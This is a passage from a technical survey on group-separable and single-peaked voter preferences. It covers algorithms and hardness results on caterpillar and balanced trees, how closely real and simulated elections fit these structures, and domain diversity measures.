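For Borda scores, Faliszewski and colleagues adapt an earlier hardness proof in which each voter ranks two serious candidates first, followed by a block of dummy candidates and then everyone else. The dummies push the other serious candidates far down the ranking, so a voter whose top two are both not elected is usually much worse represented. These rankings also fit a caterpillar tree, because the two serious candidates and the block of dummies form another chosen set ranked at the top.

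Similar changes to earlier proofs show that it is NP-hard to make someone a plurality winner by adding or deleting candidates. On an axis, deleting a candidate has only local effects. On a caterpillar tree, however, supporters of the same candidate can rank very different sets of candidates next, so deletions can interact in more complicated ways. Making someone the Condorcet winner by adding or deleting voters is also NP-hard, by a proof like the one for the Young score.

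### An algorithm that depends on the tree's height

All these hardness proofs use caterpillar trees, which are the tallest binary trees for a given number of candidates. For Chamberlin and Courant's rule, Faliszewski and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time proportional to 2^h times a polynomial in the numbers of voters, candidates and seats, where h is the height of the clone decomposition tree. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable with respect to this height.

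The algorithm divides the seats between the groups of candidates in the tree. Its difficulty is that a group's best members depend on which voters they will represent, and this depends on seats elsewhere. We can see this in the city example with five voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > C > B > N > M > L |
| 2 | N > M > L > B > A > C |
| 3 | C > A > N > M > L > B |
| 4 | B > L > M > N > C > A |
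| 5 | N > L > M > B > C > A |

Let a voter's dissatisfaction be the number of cities ranked above the voter's representative. Minimising total dissatisfaction is the same as maximising the total Borda score. Suppose that Nice is the only European city on the committee. If a North American city also has a seat, it represents voters 1 and 3, and Nice represents only voters 2, 4 and 5, whose total dissatisfaction is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. If no North American city has a seat, Nice must represent all five voters, and their total dissatisfaction is 8.

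Voters 2, 4 and 5 prefer every European city to both North American ones, and voters 1 and 3 prefer both North American cities to every European one, so we only need to know whether a North American city has a seat, not which one. The same applies at every branching above a group. If only the group's side has seats, all the voters who have reached the branching stay on that side. If both sides have seats, only the voters who rank the group's side first stay. Knowing whether the other side has a seat at each branching above a group is therefore enough to determine which voters the group must represent.

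The algorithm needs two kinds of information for each group: these answers about the branchings above it, and the number of seats available within it. For each combination, it stores the lowest total dissatisfaction that the group can achieve among the voters it must represent. Suppose that group G splits into L and R, has at most j seats, and has the list of answers s. The algorithm takes the smallest of three values:

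- best(L, j, s + alone), with all the seats in L
- best(R, j, s + alone), with all the seats in R
- the minimum over i of best(L, i, s + shared) + best(R, j − i, s + shared), with i seats in L and the other j − i in R

Here "alone" and "shared" record whether only one side has seats or both do. The conference paper prints "max" in this formula, although the goal is to minimize dissatisfaction. For a group with a single candidate, the algorithm adds up the dissatisfaction of the voters that candidate must represent. If the algorithm leaves seats empty, any remaining candidates can fill them, because an extra member never makes a voter's representative worse.

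For a committee of two cities, there are three ways to divide the seats at the root:

- With one seat on each continent, Nice has a total of 3 among voters 2, 4 and 5. Either North American city has a total of 1 among voters 1 and 3. The overall total is 4.
- With both seats in Europe, the best division gives one to Bergen and one to the south. Bergen represents voters 1 and 4 with a total of 2, and Nice represents voters 2, 3 and 5 with a total of 2. The overall total is again 4.
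- With both seats in North America, the total is 12.

Three committees therefore tie for the best result: Nice with Austin, Nice with Calgary, and Nice with Bergen.

Some nodes of a clone decomposition tree have more than two branches, which all voters rank in one fixed order or its reverse. If a committee needs members from more than one branch of such a node, the first and last branches are enough. Without voter 5, for example, every voter ranks the southern cities as Nice > Madrid > Lisbon or the reverse. Once Nice and Lisbon have seats, every voter's favourite southern city is on the committee, and adding Madrid cannot help anyone. Such nodes also make the tree shorter. If two voters have opposite rankings of 16 candidates, the clone decomposition tree has only one branching, so its height is 1.

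### How much the height matters

A candidate below h branchings has up to 2^h possible lists of answers, which is where the factor 2^h comes from.

| Candidates | Height of balanced tree | 2^h | Height of caterpillar tree | 2^h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 64 | 6 | 64 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |

On a balanced tree with m candidates and height h, 2^h is less than 2m, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. On a caterpillar tree, the algorithm may be slower than trying every committee. With 64 candidates, a caterpillar tree has height 63, and 2^63 is about 9.2 × 10^18, while there are about 1.5 × 10^11 committees of ten.

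For plurality control by adding or deleting candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues give algorithms whose running time includes a factor of 4^h, where h is the height of the tree. These problems are therefore also solvable in polynomial time on balanced trees, whose height grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. With 16 candidates, the factor is 256 on a balanced tree and about 1.07 billion on a caterpillar tree.

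The Young score needs a different method. Candidate p is a weak Condorcet winner if, at every branching between the root and p, at least as many voters rank p's side first as rank the other side first. The algorithm turns these conditions into an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Each voter's variable is 1 if the voter stays and 0 if we delete them, and the program maximises the number who stay. In the example with nine rivals, p is below nine branchings, so there are nine conditions, whereas a balanced tree with ten candidates would give at most four.

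Solving this program takes h^O(h²) time, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the profile. On a balanced tree, the factor h^O(h²) grows faster than any polynomial in m but much more slowly than an exponential function. Faliszewski and colleagues consider this a strong argument that computing the Young score is not NP-hard on balanced trees. If it were, every problem in NP would have an algorithm with a similar time bound. But this does not prove that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The same bound applies to making a candidate the Condorcet winner by adding or deleting voters.

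### Same number of rankings, different difficulty

The table compares the three structures. "Easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "open" means the works discussed here give neither such an algorithm nor a proof of NP-hardness.

| Problem | Single-peaked | Balanced tree | Caterpillar tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young winner | easy | easy | easy |
| Kemeny winner or ranking | easy | easy | easy |
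| Dodgson winner, odd n | easy | easy | easy |
| Dodgson winner, even n | easy | open | open |
| Young score | easy | open | NP-hard |
| Dodgson score | easy | open | open |
| Chamberlin–Courant committee | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| Monroe committee, Borda scores | open | open | open |
| Plurality control by adding or deleting candidates | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| Condorcet control by adding or deleting voters | easy | open | NP-hard |

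With m candidates, all three structures allow 2^(m−1) rankings, and none allows a majority cycle. Neither fact is enough to predict how hard the problems in the lower half of the table are. The majority relation determines who wins under the Young and Kemeny rules, but choosing a committee also depends on which combinations of candidates voters rank at the top, and on a caterpillar tree they can rank any combination there.

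*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* calls caterpillar preferences quite a special domain, because structure more often makes voting problems easier. Knowing that a profile is group-separable is therefore not enough to choose an algorithm. A user should first compute the clone decomposition tree and check its height, which may be small even if the profile has many candidates.

### Dodgson winners in practice

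NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so experiments on sample elections are also useful. The 2022 journal version of the complexity paper, which has the same title, adds a polynomial-time algorithm for drawing group-separable elections uniformly at random.

*Drawing a Map of Elections* measured how long a commercial solver took to find winners in elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. It tested the Dodgson rule and Harmonic Borda, a committee rule that counts a voter's highest-ranked member in full, the next at half weight, the third at one third, and so on. The table gives average times in seconds. Of the two methods for generating single-peaked rankings, one makes every candidate equally likely to be a voter's favourite, and the other makes every single-peaked ranking equally likely.

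| Preferences | Dodgson | Harmonic Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar tree | 513.0 | 44.7 |
| Balanced tree | 223.0 | 22.2 |
| Single-peaked, favourites equally likely | 252.7 | 12.2 |
| Single-peaked, rankings equally likely | 281.1 | 3.6 |
| All rankings equally likely | 251.4 | 155.7 |

For the Dodgson rule, the caterpillar elections were the slowest of the 18 types tested. They took more than twice as long as elections on a balanced tree or elections with no structure. For Harmonic Borda, they took about twice as long as the balanced elections but were much faster than the unstructured ones.

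The Dodgson times do not prove that the rule is hard to compute on a caterpillar tree. Almost all the caterpillar elections had a Condorcet winner, who automatically wins under the Dodgson rule. The solver used a general formulation of the problem and took more than eight minutes on average. Comparing the 4,950 pairs of candidates first would have found any Condorcet winner almost at once, even without finding the tree.

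## How closely elections fit an axis or a tree

Real electorates rarely fit one axis or one tree exactly. In 2017, Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh reported that PrefLib, the public archive of preference data they started in 2013, contained no single-peaked profile of complete rankings. This may no longer be true, because the archive has grown since then and small profiles often fit an axis by chance. One careless ballot can prevent an exact fit, so for large electorates it is more useful to ask how far a profile is from fitting.

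Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 more elections, in which the "voters" are often races, weeks or statistical indicators. In one dataset, each stage of the Tour de France counts as a voter, and its ranking orders the riders by their times. Several algorithms are fast only when a profile is close to a restricted domain or the voters largely agree. Boehmer and Schaar found that most of these elections were too far from meeting such conditions for the algorithms to be of much practical use. Most nevertheless had a Condorcet winner.

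A profile can almost fit an axis and still have a majority cycle. Suppose 500 voters rank a > b > c, 500 rank b > c > a and one ranks c > a > b. All but one of the 1,001 voters fit the axis a, b, c, yet a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

### Why a second axis explains less

Voters may care about more than one dimension, such as economic and social policy. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) found that preferences in two sets of election data were far from single-peaked on any one axis but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. However, two axes exactly fit only 47 to 65 per cent of the voters.

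In the two-dimensional model, every candidate has a place on both axes. If y lies between a voter's favourite and x on both axes, the voter must rank y above x. If y lies between them on only one axis, the voter may rank x and y either way. A second axis therefore removes restrictions, and with four candidates it can remove all of them. Take the axes a, b, c, d and b, d, a, c:

| Three candidates | In the middle on a, b, c, d | In the middle on b, d, a, c |
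|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | b | a |
| a, b, d | b | d |
| a, c, d | c | a |
| b, c, d | c | d |

No candidate lies between the same two others on both axes, so the model never requires a voter to rank one candidate above another. All 24 rankings fit, so every four-candidate profile is single-peaked in two dimensions, including those with majority cycles, and we learn nothing about the voters from knowing that a profile has this property.

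With five candidates, two axes always leave some restriction, because Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935 that any two orders of five objects must put some three of them in the same or the opposite order. But the restriction can be slight. On the axes a, b, c, d, e and c, d, e, a, b, only d lies between the same two candidates, c and e, both times. A voter who likes c best must rank d above e, and a voter who likes e best must rank d above c. Other voters can rank the candidates in any order, so 96 of the 120 rankings fit, compared with 16 on a single axis. With three axes, it is possible to have up to 16 candidates and no restrictions.

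The share of voters who fit is informative only when compared with the share of random rankings that would fit. Two axes exclude more rankings as the number of candidates grows, so the result of Sui and colleagues is still somewhat informative. But two axes were bound to fit somewhat better than one, whatever the voters' preferences.

### Deleting voters or candidates

Another approach keeps a single axis and counts the voters who do not fit it. In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean studied deliberative polls by measuring the largest share of people who fit a common axis. In these polls, a sample of citizens answers questions before and after discussing an issue with each other and with experts. Preferences were closer to single-peaked after the discussion. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention, and among participants who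 seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase, so discussion seems to have helped people see the options along the same dimension rather than simply agree more.

Sometimes a candidate is the problem. If voters judge all the parties but one by their economic policy, and judge the last by its leader's fame, thousands of ballots may fail to fit, but removing one party repairs them all. Research by Gábor Erdélyi, Martin Lackner and Andreas Pfandler, and by Robert Bredereck, Jiehua Chen and Gerhard Woeginger, shows that the difficulty of finding the smallest repair depends on the structure:

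| Smallest number to delete | For an axis | For a binary tree |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Candidates | polynomial time | NP-hard |

The forbidden patterns give a quick approximate answer in all four cases. Each pattern involves at most three voters and at most four candidates. An algorithm can repeatedly find a pattern and delete all its voters until no pattern is left. Any repair must delete at least one voter from each pattern the algorithm found, so the algorithm deletes at most three times as many voters as necessary. Deleting all the candidates in each pattern instead removes at most four times as many candidates as necessary.

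### Dividing the voters into groups

Deleting the voters who do not fit treats them as noise, but they may share a different structure. Kraiczy and Elkind imagine an election in which some voters judge parties by their left-right position and others by their covid-19 policy. A party's position on one axis is a poor predictor of its position on the other, so no single axis fits all voters, but each voter fits one of the two.

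This is a much stronger claim than saying that the rankings fit the two-dimensional model. With five candidates, two axes allow at most 32 of the 120 rankings, while the two-dimensional model can allow 96. But with three candidates, two axes are enough for any profile. If one axis has a in the middle and the other has b, every ranking fits at least one of them, because a voter cannot rank both a and b last.

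Yongjie Yang showed in 2020 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two axes are enough for a profile. Kraiczy and Elkind found the same for two binary trees, working independently. Their algorithm draws a network in which each different ranking is a point. It links two rankings if they contain the two-voter pattern that rules out a tree, since they must then go into different groups. Consider these four rankings:

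- ranking 1: a > b > c > d
- ranking 2: b > d > a > c
- ranking 3: d > c > b > a
- ranking 4: c > a > d > b

Rankings 1 and 3 are opposites, and so are rankings 2 and 4. Every other pair contains the forbidden pattern, so the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1 form a square. The only solution is to put rankings 1 and 3 in one group and rankings 2 and 4 in the other. Each group then fits a tree, because opposite rankings always fit the same trees.

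The patterns with three voters are harder to handle because a link can only keep two rankings apart. Suppose each of a, b and c comes second among the three in some ranking. We can sort the rankings into three piles by which of these candidates comes second. No group may contain rankings from all three piles. If two piles were both split between the groups, any ranking from the third pile would complete a forbidden pattern. So at most one pile can be split, which means that two of the piles stay whole and go into opposite groups.

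If none of the three piles contains a forbidden pattern by itself, the algorithm tries each choice of two piles to keep whole, then assigns only the rankings in the remaining pile. Every forbidden pattern includes at least one ranking whose group is already settled, so each pattern restricts at most two undecided rankings. The task is therefore a case of 2-satisfiability, a yes-or-no problem solvable in polynomial time.

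If every such set of three candidates has one pile that contains a forbidden pattern by itself, that pile has to be split, and the other two piles in the set must go into opposite groups. The algorithm links each ranking in one of those two piles to each ranking in the other. It then only has to check whether it can divide the network into two groups with no links inside either. If two piles in the same set contain forbidden patterns, both have to be split, and there is no solution.

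The problem is NP-hard with three or more groups, as Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler proved for axes and Kraiczy and Elkind proved for trees. Similarly, deciding whether a network can be coloured so that linked points differ is easy with two colours but NP-hard with three.

A profile that splits into two structured groups can still have majority cycles as a whole. Kraiczy and Elkind also say it is not yet known whether the fast algorithms for committee elections extend to profiles made up of a few structured groups. For now, dividing voters this way is mainly useful for describing them.

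### Changing ballots one swap at a time

Measuring fit by the number of deleted ballots counts a small slip the same as a completely different ranking. In *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, Faliszewski and colleagues instead count swaps of adjacent candidates, looking for the axis or tree that requires the fewest swaps in total to make every ballot fit.

If the tree is given, a ranking's distance from it is easy to compute, because the choice of which side to put first at each branching is independent of the others. Suppose a voter ranks Nice > Austin > Madrid > Lisbon > Bergen > Calgary, and the tree first separates North America from Europe. Putting Europe first means moving Austin below Madrid, Lisbon and Bergen, which reverses three pairs. Putting North America first would reverse the other five pairs of cities on different continents. The ranking already fits the remaining branchings,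 so its distance from the tree is three swaps. There is also a fast method for computing the distance from a given axis.

Choosing the axis or tree is the hard part. Finding the nearest axis was already known to be NP-hard. Faliszewski and colleagues prove the same for caterpillar trees, even with only four voters, and for balanced trees. They leave open whether the problem is NP-hard when the tree can have any shape.

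The proof for caterpillar trees builds on the Kemeny rule, which selects a single ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the ballots. Suppose two rankings fit the same caterpillar tree and have the same two candidates at the bottom, but in opposite orders. Then these candidates must be the last pair that the tree separates, and every other candidate must have taken the highest free place, so the two rankings are identical above the bottom pair. The proof adds such a pair to the ballots and makes some further adjustments, so that large parts of all the ballots must become identical in the nearest caterpillar profile. Finding that profile is then as hard as finding a Kemeny ranking, which is NP-hard for four voters.

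The root of a balanced tree splits the candidates into two halves, and each voter must rank one half above the other. Finding the best split is NP-hard if each voter may choose which half comes first, even with no other restriction. If all voters had to rank the same half first, the best halves would be the candidates with the highest and lowest average positions. One algorithm tries every combination of the voters' choices, so it is practical only when there are few voters.

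### Two algorithms for the nearest tree

The number of trees grows very quickly. Eight candidates have 135,135 binary trees, and 15 candidates have about 2.1 × 10^14. A faster algorithm finds the best tree for each set of candidates, starting with the smallest sets. For a set S, it tries every split into two groups L and R:

best(S) = min over all splits of [ cost(L, R) + best(L) + best(R) ]

Here cost(L, R) is the number of swaps needed to make each voter rank one whole group above the other, using whichever order takes fewer swaps for that voter. At any step, each candidate is in L, in R or outside S, so m candidates give at most 3^m combinations, which is 6,561 for eight candidates and about 14 million for 15. On a caterpillar tree, one group is always a single candidate, which reduces the main factor to 2^m.

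The rankings a > b > c > d and b > d > a > c fit no common tree, so at least one swap is needed. One is enough if the root separates a and b from c and d. The first ranking already fits this split, and the second fits after swapping d and a. Each group then contains only two candidates, so it can be split without further swaps.

The other algorithm takes a limit d on the total number of swaps and searches for a forbidden pattern. Each pattern that rules out a tree consists of six comparisons, two in each of three rankings or three in each of two rankings, and any repair must reverse at least one of them. The algorithm tries reversing each one, looks for another pattern in each case, and continues until it has used up the d swaps. The running time is 6^d times a polynomial in the size of the profile.

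The same method works for any domain that has a finite list of forbidden patterns. Ignoring polynomial factors, it takes 6^d steps for an axis and 8^d for a caterpillar tree, where d is the number of swaps. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of swaps, which settled an open problem from the survey by Elkind and colleagues.

This algorithm is of little practical use in large electorates, because the swaps add up over all the voters. Even the most orderly of the simulated elections described below needed about 71 swaps among 96 voters, and 6^71 is about 10^55. In timed tests on caterpillar trees, the algorithm was slower than trying every tree. The algorithm that builds up sets of candidates was usually the fastest. A general-purpose solver for integer programs, which often works well on such problems, was also slow.

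### Tests with eight candidates

Faliszewski and colleagues then measured simulated elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. They used several standard ways of generating ballots:

- In the Mallows model, each ballot is a noisy copy of one central ranking. The noise level runs from 0, where all ballots are identical, to 1, where they are completely random.
- In the urn model, voters form clusters, and everyone in a cluster has the same randomly chosen ranking.
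- In the Euclidean model, voters and candidates are random points on a line, in a square or in a space of higher dimension. Voters rank the candidates by distance.
- In single-crossing elections, the voters can stand in a line such that the preference between any two candidates changes at most once along it.

The table gives the average number of swaps per voter, based on 1,000 elections of each type. The last column shows which structure was most often nearest. "Other tree" means some other shape was closer than both a caterpillar and a balanced tree.

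| Elections | Caterpillar tree | Balanced tree | Tree of any shape | Axis | Most often nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, noise 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 | axis (100%) |
| Mallows, noise 0.5 | 3.99 | 4.62 | 3.98 | 3.67 | axis (94%) |
| Mallows, noise 0.7 | 4.66 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.35 | caterpillar (99%) |
| Completely random | 4.82 | 6.57 | 4.82 | 7.00 | caterpillar (100%) |
| Urn, larger clusters | 1.96 | 3.34 | 1.80 | 2.62 | other tree (60%) |
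| Single-crossing | 2.76 | 3.39 | 2.48 | 1.63 | axis (93%) |
| Points in a square | 2.88 | 3.69 | 2.59 | 2.81 | other tree (58%) |
| Points in five dimensions | 3.88 | 5.09 | 3.82 | 4.29 | caterpillar (43%) |

Two rankings of eight candidates can differ by at most 28 swaps. A smaller set of elections was also placed on a map using the method of *Drawing a Map of Elections*, which puts similar elections close together. All but one of these elections needed fewer than 5 swaps per voter to fit some tree, and the exception, a random election, needed 5.01. After the swaps, many elections had moved towards the point on the map where half the voters hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse. Fitting a tree may therefore make an electorate look more polarised than it is.

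A small number of swaps can still change the winner. In a test of 200 elections of each type, the nearest structured election shared at least one winner with the original in at least half the cases, and more often when the original was more structured. The test used plurality, Borda and the Copeland rule, which gives a candidate one point for each pairwise win and half a point for each tie.

Axes preserved plurality winners best, and balanced trees preserved Copeland winners best. Caterpillar trees usually did worst, except under Borda, even though they often needed the fewest swaps. The suggested explanation is that these swaps occur in the parts of the ballots that matter for choosing a winner. This is plausible, because a caterpillar tree forces the candidate it separates first into first or last place on every ballot. If many voters rank that candidate second or third, the swaps may move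 it to first place on many ballots.

### Why random rankings are close to a caterpillar tree

Fewer than five swaps per voter made the random elections fit a caterpillar tree. These elections had no structure, so the small number of swaps must be due to the tree. A ballot fits the tree only if the candidate that the tree separates first is at the top or bottom. In a random ranking of eight candidates, this candidate is equally likely to be in any place. Moving it to the nearer end takes 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 or 0 swaps, which is 1.5 on average. The next candidate then has to move to the nearer end of the remaining seven places, which takes about 1.29 swaps, and so on. The averages add up to 5.4.

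On a balanced tree, one group of four candidates must be ranked entirely above or below the other four. A random ranking usually mixes the groups, so either order requires many swaps. The root alone requires 5.2 swaps on average, almost as many as the entire caterpillar tree. Each of the two branchings below it requires an average of one more, for a total of 7.2.

The difference grows with the number of candidates. In a random ranking, a single candidate is on average about a quarter of the way from the nearer end, so fitting the ranking to a caterpillar tree reverses about a quarter of all pairs. Two large groups are almost evenly mixed in a random ranking, so putting either group first reverses nearly half the pairs between them.

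Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains*, turn this average distance into a measure of how well a domain covers the space of possible rankings. For m candidates, the largest possible distance is m(m − 1)/2, and

outer diversity = 1 − 2 × (average distance from a random ranking) / (largest possible distance).

A domain with only one ranking scores 0, and the set of all rankings scores 1. The table compares this measure with the results for random elections. The distance to a given structure is the average distance from one random ranking to a tree or axis fixed in advance. In the last column, the tree or axis is chosen to suit 96 random rankings.

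| Structure, eight candidates | Outer diversity | Swaps to a given structure | Swaps per voter to the best structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar tree | 0.613 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Balanced tree | 0.486 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Axis | 0.432 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

All three domains contain 128 rankings, so the caterpillar tree's advantage comes from how its rankings are spread out. On any binary tree, each permitted ranking is the nearest for an equal share of all possible rankings, if we divide ties evenly. On an axis, the axis order and its reverse are the nearest for far more rankings than most of the other permitted rankings are.

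In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski and colleagues prove that a caterpillar tree's outer diversity approaches 1/2 as the number of candidates grows, and that a balanced tree's approaches 0. An axis's outer diversity is about 0.04 with 1,000 candidates and also seems to approach 0, but nobody has proved that it does. Among binary trees with up to 100 candidates, caterpillar trees have the highest outer diversity and balanced trees the lowest.

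For six candidates, the same study compares every domain that excludes majority cycles but would allow one if any ranking were added. Outer diversity correlates only weakly with a domain's size (0.35) and much more strongly with the number of triples in which some candidate never comes second (0.71). This may be because domains without such triples are connected by adjacent swaps, which tends to confine them to a smaller part of the space of rankings.

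An earlier measure uses the distances within a domain. In *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) choose k representative rankings and add up the swap distances from each ranking in the domain to its nearest representative. If the total stays large as k increases, the domain does not consist of a few tight clusters. Among nine domains with eight candidates, the caterpillar tree again came first, and the axis ranked above only the single-crossing domain and the model with points on a line. Finding the best representatives is NP-hard for both single-peaked and group-separable preferences, even with just two representatives.

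### Structure in the voters or breadth in the domain

In simulated elections from the Mallows model with a noise level of 0.7, a caterpillar tree was the nearest structure 99 per cent of the time. But fitting the elections to such a tree took 4.66 swaps per voter, only 3 per cent fewer than for completely random elections. Fitting them to an axis took 5.35 swaps per voter, 24 per cent fewer than for random elections, so the axis captured more of what distinguished these voters from random ones.

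The same thing happens when voters and candidates are points in a square. A tree of some shape was nearer than an axis in about two-thirds of these elections. But the best tree needed 46 per cent fewer swaps than in random elections, while the best axis needed 60 per cent fewer. The larger drop for the axis makes sense because voters in this model rank candidates by distance and do not sort them into groups.

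The raw number of swaps is still the right measure for someone who wants to alter the ballots as little as possible, for example before running an algorithm that needs a tree. But for learning how voters think, it is more useful to compare that number with the number needed for random ballots with the same numbers of voters and candidates, because otherwise the nearest domain may just be the broadest one.

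This also applies to the real elections that Faliszewski and colleagues took from PrefLib. They selected all 3,685 with complete rankings of 3 to 15 candidates, and calculated the distances for 3,102 of them. The other 583 exceeded a time limit of one hour per election. One dataset, called Habermas, contributes 2,710 elections, so the overall averages mostly describe that dataset and the separate categories are more informative:

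- Sports results were mostly nearest to a caterpillar tree or another binary tree.
- Charts were much more often nearest to an axis.
- Data from experiments were nearest to an axis in about half the cases and to a tree in the rest, including many caterpillar trees.

As the number of candidates increased, the nearest structure was less often a caterpillar tree and more often another tree. Without a comparison with random rankings of the same size, these findings cannot show whether the sports results reflect a hierarchical structure or noise. Noisy rankings are also closest to caterpillar trees, and athletes' performance varies from one event to the next.

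*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rankings in AI benchmarks are single-peaked or group-separable. In its data from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, the candidates are language models and the voters are metrics such as accuracy and running time, each of which ranks the models in each subject. Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, 40.9 per cent gave single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects and 34.7 per cent gave group-separable rankings in all 57. Within individual subjects, the majority relation was transitive in 94 per cent of profiles, compared with 67 per cent of random profiles of the same sizes. Much of the structure comes from near-duplicate metrics. When all the metrics measured accuracy, 99 per cent of the combinations were single-peaked in every subject. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40 per cent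 of the profiles for individual subjects were single-peaked and 54 per cent were group-separable. The 40 per cent figure is weak evidence of a common axis, because many of these profiles have only three models, and 78 per cent of random profiles with three voters and three candidates are single-peaked. On OpenML, another collection of benchmark data, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the conditions tested, but 40 had a transitive majority ranking.
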